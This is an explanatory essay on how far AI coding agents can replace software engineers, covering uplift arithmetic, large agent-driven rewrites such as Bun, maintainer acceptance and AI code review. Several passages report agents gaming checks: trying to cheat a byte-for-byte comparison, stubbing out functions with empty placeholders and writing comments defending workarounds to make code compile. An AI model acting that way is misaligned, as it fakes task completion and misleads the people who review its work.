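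The forecasters also disagree about how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, thinks it needs a time horizon of about one year at 80% reliability, and Lifland thinks 125 years. A 125-year task is roughly what 125 people do in a year, and part of the disagreement is about whether to count such shared work as one task. Kokotajlo also thinks a lower success rate would be enough. One reader calculated that an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on programming programs for only ten years, so an AI with a ten-year horizon should already count as superhuman. Another reader argued that an agent could complete projects longer than its own horizon by splitting them into parts and building tools to check each part. AI Futures replied that this was a reasonable argument for lowering the requirement somewhat but hadn't seemed important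 enough to include.

Because these estimates are so far apart, a time horizon does little to help recognise the milestone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group gives most weight to uplift instead, and Kokotajlo guesses that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20x.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

What a 20-fold gain requires follows from a formula known as Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If AI makes a share $f$ of a job $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

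$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If 80% of a 100-hour job becomes ten times as fast, those 80 hours shrink to eight and the other 20 remain. The job then takes 28 hours, making it about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if the 80 hours shrank to zero, the job would be only five times as fast.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Gain if that share is 10 times as fast | Gain if that share takes no time |
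|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 5x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 20x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 100x |

With a 20-fold gain, a 100-hour job takes five hours, so people can spend at most 5% of the original time on it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the simpler version in the last column. It assumes that AI had automated 25% to 50% of AI research and development by January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.33x to 2x.

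In the example, the work that AI doesn't speed up grows from 20% of the engineer's time to 71%. Making AI another ten times faster at its share of the work would raise the overall gain from 3.6x to 4.8x, whereas halving the 20 hours of work it doesn't speed up would raise the gain to 5.6x. An engineer who is good at that work is now worth more to the company, and so is any AI that can do some of it.

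Checking the AI's work reduces the gain. If the engineer spends ten hours reviewing what the AI produced in eight, the job takes 38 hours and the gain falls to 2.6x. But the formula leaves out changes in which tasks people do and how they do them. When code takes little time to write, an engineer might build three versions and compare them instead of spending a week deciding between designs. METR deliberately left such changes out of its model to be conservative. These changes seem to have been limited in the GitHub data that Demirer and colleagues studied, since releases rose far less than commits.

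An uplift of 20x is an imperfect sign that an AI is an Automated Coder. In the earlier example, the AI met the definition when the engineers' uplift was only 4.2x, because it could do the design itself, though slowly. At another company, uplift might reach 20x while AI still couldn't do the last 5% of the work, so the company would finish nothing without its engineers. The 20x figure depends on a guess about which case is closer to the truth. The group's full model gives 32x.

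### The part of the job that isn't writing code

If writing code is a small part of an engineer's job, even perfect code generation would speed up the job only a little. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly estimates that writing code is about 20% of a software developer's work. If AI did all of it, developers would work 1.25 times as fast. If debugging takes another 20% and AI did that too, they would work about 1.7 times as fast.

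Brooks (1986) made this argument in *No Silver Bullet*, long before AI could write programs. He divided software work into essential tasks, which are working out a program's complex structure of ideas, and accidental tasks, which are expressing those ideas in a programming language and fitting them to a machine. Most of the big gains until then had come from reducing accidental work, for example through better programming languages. Brooks argued that unless accidental work takes up more than nine-tenths of all effort, eliminating it can't make programmers ten times as productive. He concluded that no single development promised a tenfold improvement within a decade.

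Naur (1985) had gone further in *Programming as Theory Building*, arguing that the main product of programming is the programmers' theory of how the program solves the problem, rather than the program itself. Programmers need this theory because software has to change as people's demands on it change. It lets them explain why each part is as it is and see where a new demand would fit. In one of his examples, a team extending another team's compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine, had the annotated code and extensive documentation. It still repeatedly proposed patches that ignored features already in the design and would have ruined its simplicity. The original team saw the problem at once and could suggest simpler solutions. The reading notes *Peter Naur* quote his view that programs decay when programmers change them without a proper grasp of the theory.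 Programmers described much the same failure in 2025 when they complained that agents wrote new mechanisms instead of using existing ones.

Neither argument shows that a machine couldn't do this part of the work. Brooks's calculation limits the value of tools that help only with accidental tasks, so it doesn't apply to an AI that also works out a program's structure. Naur's argument would rule out AI only if AI couldn't build a theory or something that serves the same purpose.

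In the December 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo suggests how AI might gain an expert's knowledge of a program. AI systems don't yet learn continuously from experience as people do, but they can keep large collections of notes, companies can retrain them regularly, and they can learn from the work of every copy in use. METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers slightly supports the idea that newcomers can catch up, since the contractors seemed to spend their extra time learning the code, which they would only need to do once. AI could also have an advantage over people, because a company can lose much of its understanding of a program when an expert leaves, but it can copy an agent's notes and training.

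This reply is weak because Naur's second team also had good notes. An agent that begins each session by reading documentation depends on the kind of record he thought was inadequate. Unlike that team, though, it can reread the whole codebase within minutes and run experiments on the program to test its understanding. Whether that understanding counts as a theory may not matter much. The practical test is whether a program still has a sound design after agents have been changing it for several years, and coding agents haven't been in use long enough to tell.

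Requirements are harder to learn than code because much of the information isn't in any file. An agent can ask customers and managers what they want, as a good engineer does, but they may not know until they see something they dislike. People still have to answer the agent's questions and choose between conflicting demands, even if the questions are excellent.

### What substitution requires at each level

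Both milestones cover coding but not a top-tier engineer's choice of problems. AI Futures has a later milestone for this, the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that is as good as the best human researcher at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. The group's members expect a fairly short gap between the coding and research milestones. One participant in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts explains that some people think automated coding will generalise well to the other skills, or will speed up research enough to automate them soon afterwards. If these people are wrong, top-tier engineers could keep their jobs for a long time after AI has taken over all the coding.

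To substitute for an engineer at each level, an AI would have to do the following:

| | Median developer | Expert developer | Top-tier engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of work | Complete tasks that someone else has specified | Turn a vague goal into a sound design | Decide which problems are worth solving |
| Knowledge | Learn enough of the codebase for each task | Understand a large codebase, including its unwritten history, and keep up as it changes | Understand how several systems and teams depend on one another, and what the organisation needs |
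| Feedback | Make good use of tests and reviewers' comments | Recognise a bad change that passes every test | Learn from results that are ambiguous or take months to arrive |
| Reliability | Need no more correction than a human colleague | Approve other people's and agents' changes without an expert checking | Notice when its own plan is failing, and drop it |
| Cost | Cost less than the salary, including the time people spend checking its work | Cost less than the salary, including the damage from mistakes that nobody else catches | Produce decisions at least as valuable, since one bad decision can cost more than a salary |

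These requirements apply to replacing one engineer while the others stay. An AI that meets only those in the first column can rely on experts to write its specifications and review its changes. A company that replaces all its engineers at once has no such experts left, so its AI has to meet the requirements in all three columns. Someone must also be able to tell which of the AI's results are wrong, because if it does 95% of tasks correctly but nobody knows which 5% failed, a person has to check them all.

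## Late 2025 to 2026: very large projects, and the harder test of a maintainer's approval

From late 2025, coding agents began to finish very large projects whose results a program can test automatically, for example against an existing program or a speed target, so that people don't have to check every result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that by March 2026, public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks. The estimate covers only tasks that need no new ideas, and it allows the AI to cost about as much as the human labour would.

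Redwood, an AI safety research group, thinks this horizon is about 20 times as long as the one on METR's tasks, and possibly over 100 times. It had expected a factor of four. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, so the same model would manage about six working weeks of checkable work, but only four to six hours of an AI company's ordinary work. Even on checkable tasks, Redwood expected the horizon for 90% success to be only hours or days at the end of 2026.

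### Recovering from mistakes

An agent can begin a checkable task by writing tests for the finished program, or a benchmark that scores it. It then writes code, runs the tests and revises the code in response to failures, repeating this for days if necessary. If several agents write tests separately, one agent's misunderstanding is less likely to end up in both the program and its tests. Agents still make poor decisions, but failing tests usually reveal these early enough for the agents to try something else.

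Suppose a project takes $n$ steps, the agent makes a serious mistake at each step with probability $q$, and the loop finds and repairs a share $c$ of the mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that none survives is

$$\left(1 - q(1-c)\right)^n$$

If a project takes 1,000 steps and an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each, its chance of a correct result is 0.004% if it repairs none of its mistakes. The chance rises to 37% if it repairs 90% of them. If it repairs 99.9%, the chance is 99% for this project and 90% for one of 10,000 steps. Once an agent is good at finding and repairing its mistakes, a small further improvement makes much longer projects possible, so Redwood expects each doubling of the horizon on these tasks to be easier than the last.

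Checkable tasks suit reinforcement learning, as contest problems do, but Redwood thinks an agent's ability to check its own work on the job matters more. It sees a gap between tasks that agents can check themselves and tasks that only the trainers can check, and a smaller gap between that second group and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

Maurice Heumann's attempt to recover the source code of a 2009 video game shows how much the quality of agents' work can depend on how it is checked. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*, the agents' code in the first month was very readable but wrong, with some of the game's logic missing and some invented. A reviewing agent approved it because it had no exact standard to apply and the writing agents' comments misled it. Heumann then had a script compare each rebuilt function with the original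 program, byte for byte. The agents at first tried to cheat this check, but 83% of the functions now match. Trying to fix the first month's code took longer than starting again would have.

Some software is hard to build through small corrections, even with good tests. Redwood's examples are programs that run on many machines at once and programs that depend on difficult algorithms, where someone has to think of a sound design for the whole. In its own trials, agents attempted two checkable projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. They did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, after one or two hours of written guidance and some later reminders. One result rivalled a commercial program in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The other was mostly worse than the best free alternative, and the code quality was low. Redwood doesn't name the projects,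 so outsiders can't check these estimates. Two companies have publicly described similar work.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript. Developers download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, uses it to run Claude Code. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year, in the language Zig. In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves once a program has finished with it, and Bun leaked memory or crashed when they forgot to release it or released it twice. Rust, another language, prevents many of these mistakes automatically.

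*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using agents to translate all 535,496 lines. Bun was very well suited to this. Its tests make over a million checks and are written in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. Sumner also asked for a close translation that kept the existing design, so the agents had a correct example for nearly everything they wrote.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read the results and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, at least two looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the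 changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In Heumann's project, where the reviewer could read the writers' justifications, removing all the comments helped a lot.

The first complete draft didn't run. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked through the failing tests, and in two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Along the way, agents sharing a copy of the code used commands that interfered with one another's work. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments defending other workarounds. He mostly responded by changing the agents' instructions rather than the code, for example by telling reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

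The new version passed every test on all six platforms after 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The cost works out at $55,000 per engineer-year, less than such engineers usually earn in the United States. By his estimate, one engineer did three engineer-years of work, or about 700 working days, in 11 days, an uplift of more than 60x. However, Sumner says the team would never have spent a year on the rewrite, so AI made a new project worthwhile rather than saving three salaries.

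Sumner lists 19 new bugs that the tests missed, all since fixed. Most were in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line both checked a result and did some necessary work. Zig always runs such a line, but the compiler leaves the Rust equivalent out of the version that users receive, so part of Bun broke for users but worked for the developers. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics accused the team of altering some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but that doesn't rule out altering them.

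Sumner works for Anthropic and used an unreleased Anthropic model, so he has a conflict of interest. But the new Bun is widely used. Claude Code has run on it since June, and the programmer Simon Willison found evidence of this in his own copy of Claude Code (Willison, 2026). The new Bun fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version and is 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's tests.

### GitHub's rewrite, one part at a time

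GitHub was more cautious when it rewrote its Copilot agent's runtime in Rust. The runtime, previously written in TypeScript, manages the agent's sessions, tools and calls to models. Stephen Toub led the rewrite. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team replaced the old code in stages, with automated tests and human review, while continuing to release new versions.

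| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Size in Rust | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| AI cost | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Approach | All at once | 128 pull requests |
| Lead engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |

Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. He estimated that a team would have needed a year or two without AI (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). His estimate is vaguer than Sumner's, and neither engineer could test what would have happened without AI. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new software in its standard form is three to six times as fast as the old.

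GitHub's publicity credited "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the new software to other programs. Jovanović also points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. The 128 pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a typical pull request had 61 changed lines, and reviewers were already struggling.

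### How much the lead engineer matters

Nobody has repeated either rewrite with a weaker engineer in charge, so the lead's contribution is hard to measure. Sumner made decisions that affected all the later work. He chose to translate the whole program at once because he had done a similar translation by hand and thought temporary code would cause more trouble. He kept the old design so that his team would still understand the program. He also knew Bun well enough to notice when the agents were producing code that compiled but did nothing. Willison (2026) calls the result "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

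Redwood's trials had much less supervision. The agents still did months of work, but they set poor priorities, stopped too early and wrote low-quality code. Redwood thinks that 15 minutes of advice per day would have helped considerably, since many of the mistakes were obvious even to someone who knew little about the project. The comparison is rough because the projects were different and Sumner had a newer model, but it suggests that agents can do most of the work without an expert, whose contribution is to make the result fit to release.

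For an engineer in this position, knowing the program matters more than knowing the language. The developer Danjou moved a command-line tool from Python to Rust even though he says he can't write Rust. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that users' knowledge of the task matters more than their profession. But knowing a program as well as Sumner knows Bun usually takes years of programming.

Both rewrites were also easier than building the same software for the first time. Bun's users and developers had spent years finding out what it should do, and had recorded much of the answer in its code and tests. The agents started with those decisions already made, so they did an enormous amount of what Brooks's essay calls accidental work and very little essential work.

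### Against strong engineers

Agents' work on the rewrites is compared with estimates of what people would have done, but two tests at Anthropic compare agents with actual engineers. Both tests involve making code run faster, and a computer can measure the speedup exactly.

The first is the test in which Claude Mythos Preview made AI training code about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher made it four times as fast in four to eight hours. Eleven months earlier, in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 had made it only about three times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading much into the size of these gains, because they depend on how inefficient the original code is. The comparison with people is more useful, since they worked on the same code. Even so, a person with several more days would surely have made the code more than four times as fast, and Anthropic doesn't say how much its best engineers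 could speed it up.

Redwood tested agents on harder material, asking them to improve some AI research code that people had already optimised well. The agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They mostly adjusted details, chose poorly between ideas and wasted time waiting for results. So the 52-fold gain is good evidence that AI finds large numbers of known improvements faster than skilled people do, but weaker evidence that it beats the best people at finding new ones.

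Anthropic's second comparison uses a hiring test for performance engineers, whose job is to make software run faster. Tristan Hume describes the test in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026). Applicants have a few hours to speed up a program for a simulated AI chip. More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024, many of them strong engineers, so it has a better human baseline than most benchmarks.

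Claude Opus 4 did better than most applicants in the time allowed. Hume then wrote a second version that started roughly where Claude got stuck, and cut the time limit from four hours to two. That version worked until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best applicants within the two hours. For the third version, Hume gave up on realistic problems and wrote puzzles for an imaginary machine with a small, unusual set of instructions, because Claude's training data contained far less code of that kind. As of January 2026, when Hume wrote, people with no time limit could still beat Claude on the original problem.

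This is probably the clearest case of AI reaching the level of very good engineers on a task that resembles their work. It did so over a couple of hours, on a small program with an exact score. Anthropic kept hiring performance engineers after Claude had matched them on the test, because the test was only a sample of the job. Hume's solution also has a drawback, since a puzzle unfamiliar to AI may be worse at predicting how well an applicant will do with ordinary code.

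### Would a maintainer accept it?

Running the code shows whether a program is faster or a translation is faithful, but most changes need a maintainer to decide whether the project should accept them. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) tested how often maintainers would accept AI's work. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, which grades repairs with hidden tests, reviewed 296 changes by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025.

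METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. Reviewers can disagree and a project's standards can change, so 100% was not a fair target for AI. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Acceptance rates were on average about 24 percentage points below the scores from automatic tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the fault or broke something else, and others worked but were poor code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again, so the results don't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models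 are also at least a year old now.

In everyday use, maintainers accept agents' work more often. Raida and Hou, of Rochester Institute of Technology, studied 25,264 pull requests that agents made on GitHub between May and July 2025. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that about 81% of them were eventually merged. But the developer who reviewed a change usually also repaired it before merging, and had often requested it, whereas METR's maintainers judged the agent's work as it stood. The 81% is therefore closer to measuring how often an agent is useful, and METR's figure of half is closer to measuring how often it can do without help. Neither figure measures how well the code holds up later, which Raida and Hou didn't examine.

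In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. The best model in Anthropic's comparison the following month, its own Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1%, so it failed to meet that standard about half the time, in the same year that agents translated Bun in 11 days. METR's figure was similar, but its tasks were different, so the similarity doesn't mean that AI has made no progress since 2025.

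### What the tests leave out

Some of the failures are ordinary bugs that no test covers. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) describes three that a second AI model found in an agent's code. In one, a loop kept overwriting the same entry, so a search function lost three of its four categories. In another, new code stopped saving data that three other files still read, which would have broken email address confirmation. In both cases the code would have run without an error message, and only someone who knew what the feature was for, or who read the other three files, would have noticed.

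Even a perfect set of tests wouldn't catch some other failures, because the program does exactly what it should today. The code may be hard to follow, which makes the next change slower and riskier, or it may ignore the existing design, which programmers were already complaining about in 2025. Over several years, such changes can make a program very expensive to maintain. Tests also can't cover requirements that nobody wrote down. In Heumann's project, agents replaced a simple lookup of a setting with one that was "orders of magnitude more expensive". An engineer could reasonably be expected to know without being told that a video game shouldn't do this.

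One researcher at Redwood thinks a lack of "taste" (good judgement where the right choice isn't obvious) is the main thing limiting agents on vaguely specified software. The researcher's impression is that taste is improving much more slowly than agents' general ability to carry out long tasks. Companies can't easily reward good taste during training because a computer can't recognise it, so the improvement has to come mostly from larger and better models. The researcher adds that faster progress in 2026 might remove this limit. Views inside AI companies differ, and many of Anthropic's staff already consider Claude's code roughly as good as their own.

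Readability arguably matters less if agents also do the maintenance. An agent can read a badly organised program faster than any person, and if rewriting a million lines costs $165,000, a company can afford to replace bad code it once would have had to keep. But poor structure slows agents down too, and the rewrites worked because the old programs were good enough to copy. Translating a program also doesn't restore a company's lost understanding of what the program is supposed to do.

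### Can agents replace the reviewer?

If passing tests isn't enough, a person or an agent has to review the code. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that an agent should now do this. He cites research at Microsoft that found human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and rarely catch deep errors in logic. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their time on review, and often wait more than a day for a reply on their own code. An agent can read the whole codebase and its history, run the tests and fix the problems it finds, at any hour.

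Monperrus thinks the usual compromise, in which agents write code and people review it, is the worst arrangement. AI produces long, plausible changes faster than anyone can study them, so reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. The company gets neither real assurance nor the full benefit of faster coding. He would keep human approval for risky changes, new designs, and code for which a named person must take legal responsibility.

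The evidence on bugs partly supports him. Anthropic examined past failures of its claude.ai service and found that an automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible before release. Engineers whom the company ranks among the best in the world at this work had missed all of them. But the automatic review would have missed the rest, and Anthropic doesn't report the number of false alarms.

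Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports more detailed figures from GitHub for several AI reviewers working together. On a benchmark of 219 proposed changes, with a budget of $3 per change, the best arrangement with a single model caught 61.3% of critical bugs, and two models from different companies caught 66.2%. In wider tests, GitHub's cheapest service caught an estimated 57% of issues at a typical cost of 19 cents per review, and its most thorough caught 67% at $7.90. The most thorough service therefore seems to catch only about ten percentage points more issues for 42 times the price, though the comparison is rough because GitHub tested the two on different sets of changes.

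These AI reviewers still miss about a third of critical bugs, and adding more of them has limited benefit if they all overlook the same ones. Monperrus accepts that a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, and proposes using several different models and training them to admit uncertainty. GitHub's result suggests that mixing models helps a little. But nobody has published a human score on the same 219 changes, so the figures don't show whether a good engineer would do better. Most human reviewers have little time, so a cheap AI review probably finds more bugs in a routine change than they do.

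Monperrus is less convincing about the other purposes of review. Part of his evidence that agents are ready is their high scores on SWE-bench, which METR's maintainers found to be a poor guide to whether a change is acceptable. And if people were never very good at finding bugs in review, they must have had other reasons to keep doing it. According to the research he cites, review is valuable mainly because it spreads knowledge of the code through a team and keeps the code maintainable. An agent can explain every change very well, but the team learns nothing unless somebody reads the explanations. Monperrus concedes that companies would have to find other ways to pass on unwritten knowledge, such as pair programming.

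How much this matters depends on who will be responsible for the program later. If people will have to change it or decide what it should do next, they need to understand it, and review is one of the few occasions when they're forced to. If agents will do all of that, human review mainly adds delay. Companies are in between, because agents write most of some programs but people are still responsible for them.

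Checking an AI reviewer's findings takes work too. In a security study by the company Forescout, which Help Net Security also describes, automated analysis of networking software took about ten hours and produced 312 possible flaws. Testing and reviewing them took about 80 more hours, and 99 were real.

Sumner's approach to Bun is a workable compromise for changes that are too large to read in full. He read a good deal of the new code next to the old, but spent much of his effort checking that the reviewing agents were catching real differences between the two versions and enforcing the translation guide. He also confirmed that the tests weren't being skipped. An engineer can do this for a million lines only when there is something reliable to compare them with. For a new product with no earlier version, somebody first has to decide what correct behaviour is.

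## 2025 to 2026: engineers at AI companies hand over the writing of code

Most everyday software work has no finished version to compare an AI's output with. The engineers who build AI models, many of them top-tier, do this kind of work with the newest agents, often before customers can use them. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and found that AI was already changing the nature of their work. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much work their staff hand over to AI. Both companies sell the models they describe, and outsiders can check very little of this data.

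### Counting the code

Before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, once Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

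Four months later the numbers were much higher. In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Infobae describes the filing in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

The two sets of figures probably don't measure the same thing. The June share covers lines merged into production code. Anthropic noted at the time that its leaders' estimates, which include scripts and experimental code, were already 90% or more, so the September share may not be a rise. A rise from eight to 45 times the 2024 level would mean output per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter. Some of that growth may be real, but "contributed" code could include experiments that nobody merges. The June figure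 also describes a typical engineer, whereas a few people running very large projects could pull up an average.

On either measure, engineers now type very little code. If output is 45 times the 2024 level and Claude writes 90% of it, the remaining 10% is 4.5 times everything engineers produced in 2024. They can hardly be typing that much. Anthropic says the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include automatically generated code and some of Claude's work that its method misses. One employee said this spring that they hadn't written any code for about five months.

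Engineers' productivity has risen less than eightfold, and far less than 45-fold. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code without accounting for quality. For example, most of the new lines in the Bun rewrite only reproduced what the program already did. Redwood Research has argued that even if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers may be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate low-value code with very little effort. The amount of code is also growing outside the AI companies. Anthropic notes that GitHub received about a billion commits in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that AI raised software releases by only 30%, so most of that extra code probably never reaches users as finished software.

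### Success without correction

The kinds of task engineers can hand over matter more than how much code the AI writes. Anthropic sorts its staff's Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty, and a Claude model judges whether each session succeeded. A session counts as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

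In one such session, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. Problems like this usually go to expert developers.

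The 76% is hard to compare with anything outside Anthropic. Engineers choose which problems to give Claude, and they may have learned which ones suit it. They may also have given it harder problems as it improved, which would hide some of its progress. A judge reading the session can't tell whether the fix still works a month later.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also found that agents succeed more often than they did in January but still need a lot of steering. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic's measure would presumably exclude many of those successes, because it doesn't count sessions that need correction.

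Many, but not all, of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code became as good as their own between late 2025 and mid-2026, and the company expected it to be better within the year. Anthropic reports no blind test, in which engineers would rate code without knowing who wrote it. In FrontierCode, the best model's changes failed the standard for merging about half the time. The code that Anthropic's engineers rate may be better because they guide and correct Claude before merging its work.

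### How much faster the staff think they are

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. It asked how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, counting only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

The restriction to projects they would have done anyway matters. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. As with the rewrite of Bun, nobody would have done this work without AI, so it didn't really save four years.

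Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR's trials had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still found the claim plausible and believes many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI. METR (2026) was more critical of an earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and considered the answers weak evidence about the overall level of risk.

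By August, Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research as a whole was lower than its researchers' estimate of how much AI had sped up their own work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. Both estimates could be right. If people did their own work four times as fast, but a third of a project's original time went on waiting for experiments to run, the project would finish only twice as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an outside estimate, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

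### More than a day's work in a day

Epoch AI looked for similar gains in public code. OpenAI develops its coding agent Codex, which has the same name as the 2021 model, in a public repository. Epoch AI collected 7,524 pull requests merged there between April 2025 and mid-June 2026, and focused on 41 core contributors.

Three AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read the description of each pull request and a sample of the changed code. Each model estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who already knew the codebase would need to produce exactly that change without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate, divided it evenly among the days on which the contributor had saved work on the change, and totaled each person's hours for each day. A daily total above 24 hours is more work than anyone could do in a day without AI.

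| Quarter | Working days examined | Days with 12 hours' work or more | Days with 24 hours' work or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 2% for spring 2025 represents just two days, so the figure of about 1% for the rest of that year is a better starting point. The rise in 2026 is much too large to be due to chance. But even in the last quarter, a contributor's merged work came to less than 12 hours on three days out of four.

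The hours are rough estimates. The models' estimates ranked the changes very similarly by size, but on a typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Very long days may also come from the way Epoch assigns hours to dates, because someone who saved a week's work on Friday would appear to have done it all that day. That could explain a few of the 24-hour days, but it would explain the increase only if contributors had changed how often they save their work.

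Even perfect estimates would give only an upper bound on the time saved. Epoch AI points out that without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently. They might have chosen a simple three-hour feature over an elaborate 30-hour one.

An engineer with four times normal output would do the equivalent of 32 hours of unassisted work in an eight-hour day, and few days in the Codex repository come close to that. The two results don't contradict each other, because Epoch's count omits reviews, meetings and work on other codebases, and Anthropic's poll covered researchers at a different company. However, the Codex data don't suggest that a fourfold gain was typical of OpenAI's engineers in the first half of 2026.

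### From assistance to autonomy

Another approach is to ask who is in charge of each piece of work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks in AI research and development, from choosing projects to watching training runs for faults. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. Epoch rates how far AI has automated each task on a scale from 0 to 5, which Anthropic labels AL0 to AL5:

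| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives the work and reviews everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
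| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects the course and approves the result |
| AL5, autonomous | Completes the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

Anthropic built an index using this scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, where people direct the AI closely. None of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

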